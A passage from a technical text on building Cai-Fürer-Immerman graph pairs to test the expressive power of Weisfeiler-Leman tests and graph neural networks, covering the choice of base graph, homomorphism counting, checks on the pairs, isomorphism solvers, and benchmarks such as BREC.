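If degree 4 is too high, one can use a wall, a grid drawn like brickwork, in which every vertex has degree at most 3. Lichter and colleagues build a wall from $k-1$ rows of $k$ bricks, which gives treewidth $k$. A wall needs about twice as many base vertices as a square grid of the same treewidth, but its gadgets are half as large, so the compact graphs are roughly the same size.

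### 3-regular expanders

For high levels, the smallest pairs come from expanders in which every vertex has degree 3. Their separators contain a fixed fraction of the vertices, so their treewidth grows in proportion to their size. The compact form has four vertices per base vertex, so the pair's size grows linearly with the level, compared with quadratically for grids and exponentially for complete graphs. *On the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Finite Groups* (Brachter and Schweitzer, 2021) describes random expanders as the usual choice.

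Weisfeiler-Leman dimension can grow at most linearly with the number of vertices. *Bounding the Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension via a Depth Analysis of I/R-Trees* (2024) proves that every graph with $n$ vertices has dimension at most $n/4 + o(n)$, meaning that the folklore test of that dimension distinguishes the graph from every non-isomorphic graph. Therefore, if $k$-FWL fails to distinguish two non-isomorphic graphs, whether or not they are a CFI pair, each has at least about $4k$ vertices when $k$ is large.

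The proofs of linear growth give only weak bounds for base graphs of practical size. The previous section showed that a separator of a 3-regular expander contains at least $\frac{h}{9+h}\,n$ vertices. With $h = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, this guarantees only three vertices, which implies a treewidth of at least 2. Any graph with a cycle already meets that bound. The actual treewidth is normally far higher, but one has to compute it.

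Computing treewidth is NP-hard even for graphs in which every vertex has degree 3, as Lichter and colleagues point out. Exact programs, such as the one in SageMath, still work for base graphs with a few dozen vertices. NetworkX offers two fast heuristics, `treewidth_min_degree` and `treewidth_min_fill_in`, but both construct a decomposition and so return only an upper bound. An overestimate makes the pair seem harder to distinguish than it is. If the heuristic returns 7 and the true treewidth is 5, the builder will claim that the pair defeats 7-WL when 6-WL already separates it. To show that a test fails, the builder needs a lower bound on the treewidth, which can come from an exact program, a bramble, or a subgraph or contraction of known treewidth such as $K_6$.

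One can generate random 3-regular graphs of a fixed size, discard any that are not connected, compute the exact treewidth of the rest and keep those with the desired value. This also provides variety, since there are 85 connected 3-regular graphs with 12 vertices and 510,489 with 20. All connected 3-regular base graphs of a given size yield CFI graphs with the same number of vertices and the same degree, so a set of pairs built this way can hold both constant while the level changes.

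$K_4$ and the Wagner graph are among the best choices for a single pair at a low level. Grids are preferable when the level must be known without computing it, or when the length should vary independently of the level. 3-regular graphs with a computed treewidth are better for a large test set or for levels well above 5-WL.

### What an exact run costs

The rule predicts the outcome of every test, but a builder may still want to run the test as a reference. In every round, $k$-FWL substitutes each of the $n$ vertices into each of the $n^k$ tuples and looks up $k$ colours each time, for a total of $k \cdot n^{k+1}$ lookups per graph.

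| Base graph | Vertices | Run in which the test fails | Tuples per graph | Run that separates the pair | Tuples per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_4$ | 16 | 2-FWL | 256 | 3-FWL | 4,096 |
| Wagner graph | 32 | 3-FWL | 32,768 | 4-FWL | 1,048,576 |
| $K_5$ | 40 | 3-FWL | 64,000 | 4-FWL | 2,560,000 |
| $K_6$ | 96 | 4-FWL | 84,934,656 | 5-FWL | 8,153,726,976 |

An ordinary computer can easily handle the separating run for the $K_5$ pair. At four bytes per colour, the colours of one graph take about 10 megabytes, and each round needs about 410 million lookups per graph. In the original form, the graphs over $K_5$ have 80 vertices instead of 40, which multiplies the number of tuples by 16, to 41 million.

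For the $K_6$ pair, 8.2 billion colours take about 33 gigabytes per graph. Keeping the old and new colours of both graphs in memory requires about 130 gigabytes, and each round takes about 3.9 trillion lookups per graph. This is possible on a large server with carefully written code, but not as a routine check. The run that shows 5-WL failing needs much less computation, because 4-FWL has the same power and uses only 85 million tuples.

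Neural networks that imitate these tests reach the limit earlier because they store a vector for each tuple, whereas the tests store a colour. In *Extending the Design Space of Graph Neural Networks by Rethinking Folklore Weisfeiler-Lehman*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2023) call the $O(n^k)$ memory impractical for large graphs even at $k = 3$. With vectors of 64 four-byte numbers, one layer of a network modelled on 4-FWL would output about 655 megabytes for one graph of the $K_5$ pair, and one layer modelled on 5-FWL would output about 2.1 terabytes for one graph of the $K_6$ pair.

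## Choosing a base graph for architectures between the levels

The treewidth of the base graph determines which Weisfeiler-Leman tests separate a CFI pair, but many networks match none of these tests. One such network marks two vertices, runs message passing on the marked graph, repeats this for every choice of two vertices and pools the results. It separates the pair over $K_4$, which has treewidth 3, but fails on the pair over the 2 × 6 grid, which has treewidth 2. Of these two pairs, 3-WL separates only the grid pair. Treewidth therefore cannot rank pairs by difficulty for both this network and 3-WL, and choosing a base graph for such a network requires a description of what the network can compute. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of network by the small patterns that each can count.

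### Homomorphism counts

We write $\hom(F,G)$ for the number of homomorphisms, or edge-preserving maps, from a pattern $F$ to a graph $G$. Such a map may send two non-adjacent vertices of $F$ to the same vertex of $G$.

Let $F$ be the path $a - b - c$, and let $G$ be either the hexagon or the two separate triangles. There are six choices for the image of $b$, then two for $a$ and two for $c$, so $\hom(F,G) = 6 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 24$ in both cases. Of these maps, 12 send $a$ and $c$ to the same vertex. Any tree with $m$ edges has $6 \cdot 2^m$ homomorphisms to either graph, because every vertex of $G$ has two neighbours. A triangle has 12 homomorphisms to the two triangles and none to the hexagon.

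A network *can count* $F$ if its output for $G$ always determines $\hom(F,G)$. It need not output the number itself. Message-passing networks can count exactly the forests (graphs without cycles), which is why they fail on the hexagon and the triangles. To describe an architecture completely, a family of patterns has to meet two conditions:

1. The architecture gives two graphs the same output exactly when every pattern in the family has equally many homomorphisms to both.
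2. For every pattern outside the family, there are two graphs with the same output but different counts of that pattern.

Zhang and colleagues found such families for the architectures below, assuming enough layers and injective update functions.

| Architecture | How it works | Patterns it can count |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing | One vector per vertex | Forests |
| Subgraph network | Message passing on every copy of the graph with one marked vertex | Graphs that become forests after deleting some vertex |
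| Subgraph network with $k$ marks | The same with $k$ marked vertices | Graphs that become forests after deleting at most $k$ vertices |
| Local 2-GNN | One vector per pair of vertices; each update replaces one entry with a neighbour of that entry | Graphs with a strong nested ear decomposition |
| Networks modelled on $k$-FWL | One vector per $k$-tuple | Graphs of treewidth at most $k$ |

A nested ear decomposition builds a connected graph from a path by attaching further paths, called ears, each to one earlier path. An ear attached at both ends spans a stretch of that earlier path. In the strong version, the stretches spanned on any one path must be nested inside one another. The ordinary version also allows them to lie side by side, and the graphs with an ordinary decomposition are exactly those of treewidth at most 2.

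### The pair over a pattern that a network cannot count

The CFI pair over $F$, which this literature calls the Fürer graph and twisted Fürer graph of $F$, turns a pattern into a test. For the architectures in the table, the rule is:

> An architecture separates the CFI pair over a connected base graph $F$ if and only if it can count $F$.

Roberson showed that $F$ has more homomorphisms to the untwisted graph than to the twisted one, so an architecture that can count homomorphisms from $F$ must give the two graphs different outputs. Proving the converse requires a pebble game adapted to each architecture. For networks modelled on $k$-FWL, the rule reduces to the treewidth threshold.

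### A subgraph network on the 2 × 4 grid

The adapted game is played on the base graph and uses the parity argument from the previous section. Pebbles divide the base edges into regions, where two edges are in the same region if a path connects them without passing through a pebble. Duplicator selects which regions contain an odd number of broken edges, and always keeps an odd number of regions selected. The selection changes only where placing a pebble splits a region or lifting a pebble merges several regions. Spoiler wins once a selected region is a single edge with pebbles at both ends.

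The architecture determines how Spoiler may move. For a subgraph network, the first pebble is the mark and stays where Spoiler puts it. Spoiler can move the second pebble to any vertex, which corresponds to pooling over all vertices. Spoiler can also slide it to a neighbouring vertex, which corresponds to passing a message. To do this, Spoiler places a third pebble on the neighbour and then removes the second.

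To separate subgraph networks from Local 2-GNNs, Zhang and colleagues chose the 2 × 4 grid. Its top row is numbered 1 to 4 and its bottom row 5 to 8. Wherever Spoiler puts the mark, at least one of the two end squares, 1-2-6-5 or 3-4-8-7, does not contain it. Duplicator keeps the region containing that square selected. A single pebble on the square does not split it, because its edges stay connected around the other side. If Spoiler slides the pebble along one side, there are briefly pebbles at both ends of that side, and Duplicator selects the region with the other three sides. When the old pebble leaves, the fourth side rejoins that region. Spoiler therefore never wins, and the subgraph network cannot distinguish the two graphs in the pair, which have 24 vertices each in the compact form.

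The argument works for any base graph in which no vertex lies on every cycle. If some vertex does, Spoiler places the mark on it and slides the second pebble through the remaining forest, always into a selected branch, until the branch ends.

A Local 2-GNN separates the grid pair. The grid has a strong nested ear decomposition that starts with the path 4-3-2-1-5-6-7-8 and adds the edges 2-6, 3-7 and 4-8, each spanning a longer stretch of the path than the one before. In the game, Spoiler can now slide both pebbles along the two rows together, shrinking the region left to Duplicator to a single edge.

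A smaller base graph, two triangles joined by an edge $xp$ with $x$ in one triangle and $p$ in the other, serves the same purpose and shows more clearly what the subgraph network misses. The compact pair has 16 vertices per graph. In each of the gadgets for $x$ and $p$, two of the four vertices lie on a triangle and two do not. When the twist is on $xp$, the untwisted graph joins the vertices on triangles in one gadget to those on triangles in the other, while the twisted graph joins them to those not on triangles. A subgraph network can detect whether the marked vertex lies on a triangle, but it cannot detect in the same copy whether an unmarked neighbour does.

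### Tasks about single vertices and pairs of vertices

A graph neural network uses the vectors of single vertices to predict a property of each atom, and the vectors of pairs to predict whether two people in a social network know each other. For these tasks, the pattern has one or two marked vertices, called roots. With one root, the question is whether a vertex's vector determines how many homomorphisms send the root to that vertex.

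The number of copies of a cycle in a graph is a fixed combination of the homomorphism counts of all the patterns the cycle can fold onto. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network can determine the number of copies only if it can determine every one of these homomorphism counts. A subgraph network can do so for cycles of up to 7 vertices in the whole graph, but only up to 4 for cycles through a given vertex, called the root. It fails for the 5-cycle because that cycle can fold onto a triangle with a tail that ends at the root. The network computes the root's vector from the copy of the graph in which the root is marked, and it cannot count this pattern because deleting the root leaves the triangle intact. A Local 2-GNN can count cycles of up to 7 vertices in both cases.

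The ordinary CFI pair over a pattern may not reveal such a limit. Suppose a network is as strong as 3-WL, and the pattern has roots $w$ and $x$, both adjacent to $b$ and $c$, with $b$ and $c$ also adjacent to each other. Counting this pattern would show whether common neighbours of two vertices are adjacent, which the network's vector for the two vertices does not determine. For example, the two common neighbours of non-adjacent vertices are never adjacent in the rook's graph but sometimes are in the Shrikhande graph, and 3-WL does not distinguish the non-adjacent pairs. However, 3-WL does separate the pattern's CFI pair, because the pattern has treewidth 2.

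Zhang and colleagues therefore enlarge the base graph with a clique. They add two new vertices for a pattern with two roots, or three for a pattern with one root, and join the new vertices and the roots into a 4-clique. They build the CFI pair over this enlarged base graph, with the twist in the original pattern. The test takes a set of vertices from the roots' gadgets in each graph and compares their vectors. If the network cannot count the rooted pattern, some choice of these vertices gives equal vectors but different counts. For the pattern above, each compact graph has 48 vertices.

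The clique works because the game now starts with pebbles on the roots. Spoiler can lift them later, but Duplicator can then move the twist into the clique, where Spoiler cannot catch it with three pebbles. Spoiler therefore has to win without letting Duplicator move the twist out through a root, which is the same restriction that the rooted count imposes.

### Networks that use eigenvalues and eigenvectors

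Some networks add information from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, such as the adjacency matrix. Eigenvectors are ambiguous because reversing the sign of one gives an equally valid eigenvector. The matrix $P_\lambda$ that projects onto the space of eigenvectors with eigenvalue $\lambda$ avoids this ambiguity. Zhang, Zhao and Maron (2024) studied a general network of this kind, the Eigenspace Projection GNN (EPNN), in *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks*. Each vertex $u$ in an EPNN receives a message from every vertex $v$, along with the values $(\lambda, P_\lambda(u,v))$ for all eigenvalues.

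EPNN is strictly weaker than 3-WL. The proof places it below a subgraph network that, when updating $v$ in the copy where $u$ is marked, also reads the vector of $v$ from the copy where $v$ itself is marked. The bound holds because the projections carry the same information as the number of walks of each length from $u$ to $v$, and message passing can count those walks once $u$ is marked.

The bound holds for the adjacency matrix and for both usual forms of the Laplacian matrix, which combines adjacency with vertex degrees. It also covers networks that use shortest-path, resistance or random-walk distances, including the Graphormer and GRIT transformers. Any base graph of treewidth at least 3, such as $K_4$, therefore gives a pair that none of these networks can separate. Adding the projections to a network that already matches $k$-WL, for $k \geq 3$, does not let it separate any more pairs.

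Within this class, expressiveness depends on how a network combines the eigenvalues. BasisNet, which processes the projection for each eigenvalue separately before combining the results, is strictly weaker than EPNN. A slightly stronger model that still keeps the eigenvalues separate cannot recover all the information in shortest-path distances. The 2024 paper separated these variants using CFI pairs over five base graphs. A program can check each pair, but the paper left open why those base graphs separate the variants.

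Gai, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks*, answered this question for EPNN with the adjacency matrix. It can count exactly the *parallel trees*, which one obtains from a tree by replacing each edge with one or more paths between the same two ends. With $d$ layers, the network can count the parallel trees that come from a tree of depth at most $d$. Three base graphs follow from this description:

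- **Two triangles joined by an edge.** Each triangle consists of two parallel paths, so this is a parallel tree. Its depth is 2. A spectral network with two layers separates the pair, but one with a single layer fails, as does a subgraph network.
- **A fan, one vertex joined to all four vertices of a path.** Deleting the hub leaves the path, so a subgraph network separates the pair. The fan has no cut vertex, so it could only be a parallel tree if it consisted of parallel paths between two vertices. Then at most two vertices would have degree 3 or more, but the fan has three. The spectral network therefore fails at any depth.
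- **A chain of $2d+1$ triangles, each sharing a vertex with the next.** A spectral network needs $d+1$ layers to separate this pair.

The first two pairs together show that spectral networks and subgraph networks are incomparable. The chains disprove a conjecture that a constant number of layers is always enough. Gai and colleagues conclude that the number needed grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

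This description may not apply to networks that use a Laplacian. Zhang, Zhao and Maron suspect that the normalised Laplacian is strictly more powerful, so a prediction that those networks will fail is safe only for pairs that the upper bound cannot distinguish.

These limits can go unnoticed on ordinary training data. Gai and colleagues trained several networks to predict the homomorphism counts of five patterns. The spectral network's normalised error was 0.045 and 0.046 on the two patterns it can count, and 0.053 and 0.048 on two that it cannot. That difference is too small to reveal a limit to anyone who didn't already know of it. Gai and colleagues read the results as broadly in line with the theory, but only the fifth pattern, with an error of 0.303, showed a clear failure. A network can estimate a count well on typical graphs without being able to determine it, and a CFI pair removes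 the clues that such an estimate relies on.

### Loopy tests

*Weisfeiler and Leman Go Loopy* (Paolino, Maskey et al., 2024) introduced the $r$-loopy Weisfeiler-Leman test, which extends 1-WL with information about the cycles through each vertex. A vertex $v$ collects the colours of its neighbours and the colours along every path of at most $r$ edges that connects two different neighbours of $v$ and avoids $v$. A path with $q$ edges forms a cycle of length $q+2$ together with $v$, so the test can count cycles up to length $r+2$.

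In the compact pair over a cycle of length $n$, one graph is two disjoint $n$-cycles and the other is a single $2n$-cycle. In an $n$-cycle, the two neighbours of a vertex are connected by a path with $n-2$ edges that avoids the vertex. The $r$-loopy test therefore separates the pair only if $r \geq n-2$. 3-WL separates it for every $n$, so no fixed $r$ is enough for the $r$-loopy test to match 3-WL.

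The loopy test can do better than 3-WL on the pair over $K_4$, the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph. Their cycle counts first differ at length 8, so the 6-loopy test separates them. The 5-loopy test still fails if it uses only the colours along each path, because both graphs are so symmetric that all their vertices keep the same colour, and the test can then compare only cycle counts.

For each $k \geq 3$, some cycle is long enough to fold onto the complete graph $K_{k+1}$. This complete graph has treewidth $k$, so $k$-WL cannot determine how many copies of the cycle a graph contains, but a loopy test with large enough $r$ can. Therefore, no level of $k$-WL bounds all the loopy tests. No loopy test bounds 3-WL either, so the two hierarchies are incomparable.

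Paolino and colleagues proved that the $r$-loopy test can count homomorphisms from cactus graphs, in which no two cycles share an edge, as long as the cycles have length at most $r+2$. The test therefore separates the pairs built from these base graphs. It also separates some graphs that cactus homomorphism counts cannot. Every cactus has treewidth at most 2 and hence equally many homomorphisms to the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, but the 6-loopy test separates these two graphs. Choosing a base graph outside this family therefore does not guarantee that the loopy test fails.

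### From two architectures to a base graph

Suppose a pair should defeat architecture A but not architecture B. If both have a complete description by patterns, the search for a base graph takes four steps:

1. Write down which patterns each architecture can count, including any limit that comes from its number of layers.
2. Look for a connected graph that B can count and A cannot. If A can count everything that B can, no pair of graphs will do.
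3. Among the candidates, choose one with a small CFI pair, preferring base graphs of low degree.
4. Build the pair and run the idealised colouring procedures of A and B on it to catch mistakes in the first three steps.

The following base graphs cover common comparisons. The triangle with another triangle on each side comes from *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman*. "Spectral network" means EPNN with the adjacency matrix.

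| A, which fails | B, which separates | Base graph | Vertices in each compact graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | Subgraph network | Triangle | 6 |
| Subgraph network | Local 2-GNN, or spectral network with 2 layers | Two triangles joined by an edge | 16 |
| Spectral network | Subgraph network | Fan over a path of four vertices | 20 |
| Spectral network with $d$ layers | The same with $d+1$ layers | Chain of $2d+1$ triangles | $20d+6$ |
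| Local 2-GNN | 3-WL | Triangle with a further triangle on each side | 30 |
| 3-WL | Subgraph network with 2 marks | $K_4$ | 16 |
| Subgraph network with 2 marks | 3-WL | 2 × 6 grid | 40 |

The method works only for networks that have such a description, and some don't. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* constructs an artificial network that outputs the length of the graph if the graph is a single cycle of odd length and runs ordinary message passing otherwise. This network separates a 9-cycle from three triangles, so it is stronger than message passing. But it can count only forests, because none of the CFI graphs used to show the limits of message passing is a single odd cycle. The patterns it can count therefore don't determine its output. The paper conjectures that this cannot happen for a network that corresponds to a colouring procedure run until the colours are stable.

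More often, a description may exist but nobody has found it, as with the loopy tests. It is then enough to find a base graph that B can separate according to a proven lower bound and that A cannot separate according to a proven upper bound. For example, if A is Laplacian-based, any graph that a Local 2-GNN cannot count meets the condition on A, because Local 2-GNNs are stronger than EPNN with any of the three matrices. If no such bounds are known, one can generate small base graphs and run both colouring procedures on the pair built from each. Finding a pair that only B separates is a proof, but an unsuccessful search does not rule out such a pair from a larger base graph.

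## Checking the pair before testing a model

A small programming error can make a CFI pair useless as a test. If the error gives the two graphs different numbers of vertices, almost any network can separate them, and if it leaves out the twist, no network can. Five checks catch the usual mistakes. The 1992 proof that the two graphs differ relies on colours, but benchmarks usually give networks uncoloured graphs, so the first step is to establish whether the graphs still differ without colours.

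### What the colours do in the 1992 proof

The proof counts switched pairs, the outer pairs in which an isomorphism maps the $a$ vertex to a $b$ vertex. This count makes sense only if the isomorphism maps gadgets to gadgets and outer pairs to outer pairs. Cai and colleagues ensure this by giving each gadget its own colour and making each outer pair recognisable within its gadget.

Without colours, more isomorphisms are possible. The gadget for a base vertex of degree 3 is a $K_4$ with an extra vertex in the middle of each edge. It has 24 symmetries, but only four of them map each outer pair to itself. In the gadget for degree 4, all eight inner and all eight outer vertices have four neighbours, and *Some remarks on the uncolored versions of the original CFI-graphs* describes a symmetry that exchanges the inner vertices with the outer ones. Over a cycle, the untwisted graph consists of two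 cycles, and rotating one of them by a single step while the other stays in place is a symmetry that splits every gadget.

Without colours, an isomorphism between the two graphs could conceivably have failed to map whole gadgets to whole gadgets, and the parity count would not have ruled it out. A benchmark built on such a pair would require networks to distinguish two isomorphic graphs, and every network that ignores vertex order would fail, however expressive it was.

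### Why the colours can go

In *Some remarks*, Chen, Flum and Liu ruled this out for the original form. Their proof uses short cycles to identify the gadgets. If a base vertex has degree at least 3, any two vertices of its gadget lie on a common cycle of length at most 8. A cycle through three or more gadgets has length at least 9, because it takes at least two steps inside each gadget and one step to reach the next. A cycle through exactly two gadgets is also longer than 9. Isomorphisms preserve cycle lengths, so they map each of these gadgets to a whole gadget.

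The outer vertices of such a gadget are the ones with a neighbour outside it. Two of them form a pair if every inner vertex is adjacent to exactly one of the two, so isomorphisms preserve the pairs as well. The argument extends from one such gadget along the connections to neighbouring gadgets of degree 1 or 2, and so through the whole graph. Any isomorphism between the two graphs would then be a symmetry of the base graph followed by an isomorphism that preserves the colours, and the 1992 proof rules out such a colour-preserving isomorphism.

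Base graphs without a vertex of degree 3 or more are paths and cycles, and for these one can compare the untwisted and twisted graphs directly. Over a path with $m$ edges, the untwisted graph consists of one path with $3m-2$ edges and one with $3m$, while the twisted graph consists of two paths with $3m-1$ edges each.

If every base vertex has degree at least 3, a single first-order formula can express that two vertices have the same colour, which recovers the colouring. The formula combines statements from the proof, such as "$x$ and $y$ lie on a common cycle of length at most 8" and "$x$ has a neighbour in another gadget". Almost all graphs are connected and have minimum degree at least 3, so the formula works for almost all base graphs. It does not cover grids, because their corners have degree 2, but the proof of non-isomorphism still applies to them. No formula works for all base graphs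 with at least one vertex of degree 3, because such a graph can have a long path attached, and a fixed formula cannot express where one gadget ends and the next begins far along that path.

Deleting the colours does not change the pair's level either. The treewidth rule already covered the uncoloured compact form, and *Understanding uncolored CFI-graphs* (Chen, 2026) reports that it also holds for the uncoloured original form.

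The compact form differs in that its gadgets may be impossible to recover without colours, although its graphs are still non-isomorphic, as Roberson's homomorphism counts show. Over $K_4$, the untwisted graph is the 4 × 4 rook's graph, which has 1,152 symmetries. Only 192 of them map every gadget to a gadget. The others map some gadget to a set of four vertices that is not a gadget, so no formula or network that ignores vertex order can single out the gadgets.

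### Five checks

The first check is to run an isomorphism solver on the two graphs and confirm that they are not isomorphic. This catches a missing twist or an even number of twists. For example, if the base vertices are integers, calling the earlier function `compact_cfi` with `odd_at="0"` instead of `odd_at=0` returns the untwisted graph without an error message. Suitable solvers include nauty, Traces and bliss. NetworkX's `is_isomorphic` is fine for the pair over $K_4$ but can take very long on larger pairs because it does not use symmetries to shorten its search.

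A bug can also make the graphs non-isomorphic, so the second check is to build a graph with two twists and confirm that it is isomorphic to the untwisted one. Changing the default in `compact_cfi` to `odd_at=()` and the condition `v == odd_at` to `v in odd_at` lets the function accept a set of base vertices.

Suppose the code has `range(start, len(edges), 2)` where it should have `len(edges) + 1`. Over $K_4$, the even gadgets are still correct, but the odd gadget lacks the set of all three edges, so the twisted graph has 15 vertices instead of 16. The first check passes, and a network could separate the pair just by counting vertices. With two twists the graph has 14 vertices, so the second check fails. The two twists should be at different base vertices, preferably far apart. The second check also fails if the base graph is accidentally disconnected and the twists lie in different components,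 because they cannot cancel.

Solvers differ in which of their answers are reliable. Najem and Mouawad's diffusion-based method verifies every isomorphism it reports, but they do not prove that it finds every isomorphism that exists, so it is suitable for the second check but not the first.

Third, an exact Weisfeiler-Leman run should fail to separate the graphs at the intended level and succeed at the next. For the pair over the Wagner graph, 3-FWL has to fail and 4-FWL has to succeed. Success at the lower level points to an overestimated treewidth, a confusion between $k$-WL and $k$-FWL, or a bug that the solver could not detect. Failure at the higher level means that the pair is harder than intended. Both graphs must share one table of colours, because numbering the colours separately in each graph can hide real differences or create false ones. If the higher run takes too much computation,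 an exact treewidth computation has to replace it.

The fourth step is to renumber the vertices of each graph at random. A construction program usually lists the vertices gadget by gadget, so the twist always changes the same entries of the adjacency matrix. Any part of a model that depends on vertex order could learn to look there. In NetworkX, `relabel_nodes` is not enough, since it changes the names but keeps the order in which the graph stores the vertices, and `to_numpy_array` then returns the same matrix as before. The following function changes the order itself:

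```python
def shuffled(G, rng):
    order = list(G)
    rng.shuffle(order)
    new = {v: i for i, v in enumerate(order)}
    edges = [(new[u], new[v]) for u, v in G.edges]
    rng.shuffle(edges)
    H = nx.Graph()
    H.add_nodes_from(range(len(order)))
    H.add_edges_from(edges)
    return H
```

Here `rng` is a generator such as `random.Random(1)`. The two graphs need independent permutations, and the solver should confirm that each renumbered graph is isomorphic to its original. It is best to run this test on the files the network will read, so that it also catches errors in saving and loading.

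Eigenvectors should be computed only after the renumbering. CFI graphs can have highly repeated eigenvalues. For example, the adjacency matrix of the rook's graph has only three different eigenvalues, with multiplicities 1, 6 and 9. For a repeated eigenvalue, a numerical library returns one of infinitely many possible sets of eigenvectors, and which set it returns can depend on the vertex order. A network that uses these vectors directly as input may therefore give different outputs for two copies of the same graph. The reliability check in the BREC benchmark can detect this error.

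The last check is that no input feature marks the twist or the gadget. The vertex names in `compact_cfi` contain the sets $S$, and a network that receives the size of $S$ can detect the twist by finding an odd size. Features that number the vertices within a gadget are just as harmful, because they let even 1-WL compare the connections one by one. A feature that marks only the gadget acts as a colour and does not lower the Weisfeiler-Leman level, but it can make training easier, and the results are then not comparable with those on uncoloured graphs. The safest input is the same constant for every vertex.

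### Why solvers handle CFI graphs well

Practical solvers begin with colour refinement. When it stops making progress, they *individualise* a vertex (give it a colour of its own) and refine again. They repeat this until every vertex has its own colour, and go back to try other choices where necessary.

A solver that individualises vertices should need many steps on CFI graphs. Dawar and Khan (2018), in *Constructing Hard Examples for Graph Isomorphism*, explain that if individualising $j$ vertices is enough to give every vertex its own colour, $(j+2)$-FWL identifies the graph. Over a base graph of treewidth $t$, $(t-1)$-FWL fails, so the solver has to individualise at least $t-2$ vertices. Since it has several options at each step, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps.

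Symmetries make most of these combinations redundant. For any cycle in the base graph, exchanging $a$ and $b$ at both ends of each of its edges is a symmetry of the CFI graph, because every gadget on the cycle undergoes two exchanges, which preserve it, and parallel connections stay parallel. The same is true for any set of base edges with an even number of edges at every base vertex. A base graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges has $2^{m-n+1}$ such sets, so each CFI graph has at least that many symmetries. Symmetries of the base graph can add more.

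In the coloured original form, these symmetries match the endings of the search exactly. Take a spanning tree of the base graph, which contains all its vertices and leaves out $m-n+1$ edges. Suppose the solver individualises one vertex of an outer pair for each omitted edge. At each leaf of the tree, only one pair is then undecided, and the parity rule determines it. Refinement continues inwards from the leaves until every vertex has its own colour. With two options for each individualised pair, the search has $2^{m-n+1}$ possible endings, and a symmetry maps any ending to any other.

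A solver that uses the symmetries therefore needs to follow only one branch to its end, plus enough others to find those symmetries. For a 3-regular base graph with 100 vertices, there are $2^{51}$ endings, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>, but combinations of only 51 symmetries can map any ending to any other.

In 1992, Cai and colleagues left open whether their graphs would slow down nauty, which already used symmetries in its search. In 1996, Miyazaki adapted the construction so that the then-current version of nauty took exponential time. According to Neuen and Schweitzer, most modern solvers handle both kinds of graph reasonably well, mainly because of the symmetries. A solver can therefore decide efficiently whether two graphs are isomorphic even when $k$-WL fails to distinguish them for large $k$.

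### Graphs that are hard for solvers too

To slow down the solvers, Neuen and Schweitzer set out to build graphs that have no symmetries but still resist Weisfeiler-Leman tests. They started from the *multipedes* of Gurevich and Shelah, which have both properties.

The symmetries of a CFI graph that keep every outer pair in place are the solutions of its linear system with all right-hand sides set to 0. Each unknown appears in only two equations, so the system has many solutions. Neuen and Schweitzer let each unknown appear in four equations.

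The construction starts with two copies of a ring of $2n$ vertices in which each vertex is also joined to the one opposite, as in the Wagner graph. Each copy has $3n$ edges. A random one-to-one matching assigns each edge of the first copy a partner in the second, and the two edges share a single outer pair. Swapping $a$ and $b$ in some of the pairs preserves all the gadgets only if the corresponding edges form disjoint cycles in both copies. The probability that a random matching gives a graph with any symmetry is at most of order $(\log n)^2/n$, and in the experiments it was close to 0 even for small $n$.

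The graph has $22n$ vertices, with four inner vertices for each of the $4n$ gadgets and two for each of the $3n$ pairs. Since there are $4n$ equations for $3n$ unknowns, Gaussian elimination can select $3n$ equations that exclude every symmetry of this kind, which reduces the graph to $18n$ vertices. Bypassing the outer pairs, as in the compact form, then leaves $12n$. Neuen and Schweitzer call the resulting graphs *shrunken multipedes*.

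They tested five solvers, bliss, nauty, Traces, saucy and conauto, with a limit of three hours per instance. The fastest on these shrunken multipedes was nauty:

| Vertices | Time of the fastest solver |
|---|---|
| 288 | 0.01 seconds |
| 576 | 0.4 to 1 second |
| 720 | 19 seconds |
| 864 | 277 to 280 seconds |
| 1,296 | 7,447 seconds |
| 1,344 | No solver finished |

For comparison, Traces took 5 seconds on a 1,302-vertex graph built from a projective plane, a type of graph that had been among the hardest available. The difficulty of shrunken multipedes also depends on the random matching. No solver finished on one graph with 1,152 vertices, although nauty solved a larger one. Gadgets based on groups other than the two-element group did not produce harder graphs.

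Dawar and Khan reached a similar result with random systems of equations with three unknowns per equation. They kept only systems whose only solution sets every unknown to 0, which again removes the symmetries. Traces failed to finish in time on most of their larger graphs, often because it ran out of memory. The other solvers did much better, but their running times still appeared to grow exponentially.

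These graphs are less useful for testing networks because their exact Weisfeiler-Leman level, unlike that of a CFI pair, is unknown. Dawar and Khan could not determine it for the graphs they built. They would have needed around ten million equations for their theory to guarantee even a very low level, so they measured difficulty indirectly, by how much time a logic solver saved when it used Gaussian elimination.

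Even the multipedes are hard only for the solvers in use. Their vertices have bounded degree, so Luks's algorithm handles them in polynomial time.

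## Running the test on a network

Rounding error usually makes a network's outputs differ even for two copies of the same graph, so the tester needs a rule for telling when a difference is real. Many researchers use the rule and the graphs from BREC, a benchmark that Wang and Zhang (2023) introduced in *Towards Better Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness with BREC Dataset*. BREC contains 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs, 100 of which are CFI pairs.

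### The test sets before BREC

Three earlier collections served the same purpose:

| Test set | Graphs | Essentially different graphs | Vertices per graph | Strongest test that fails | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | 1,200 | 6 | 33 to 73 | 1-WL | Sort into 2 classes |
| CSL | 150 | 10 | 41 | 1-WL | Sort into 10 classes |
| SR25 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 3-WL | Sort into 15 classes |

Each EXP graph has a core and a second component. The two graphs in a pair differ only in their cores, and the second component, which is the same in both, only adds noise. The 600 pairs share three different core pairs. CSL consists of ten rings of 41 vertices with extra links, each in 15 copies with different vertex numberings. Most networks that exceed 1-WL score close to 100% on both sets.

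SR25 has the opposite problem, because its 15 strongly regular graphs all have the same parameters and 3-WL cannot distinguish any of them. A network bounded by 3-WL classifies one graph in 15 correctly (6.67%), while a network that can separate some of the graphs usually separates them all. Two networks whose expressive power differs but lies between 1-WL and 3-WL therefore get the same scores on all three sets.

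### The four categories of BREC

BREC draws its pairs from several sources, so that a score can take many values between these extremes. 1-WL fails on all 400 pairs.

| Category | Pairs | Contents | Pairs that 3-WL separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60 | Non-regular graphs with 10 vertices | 60 |
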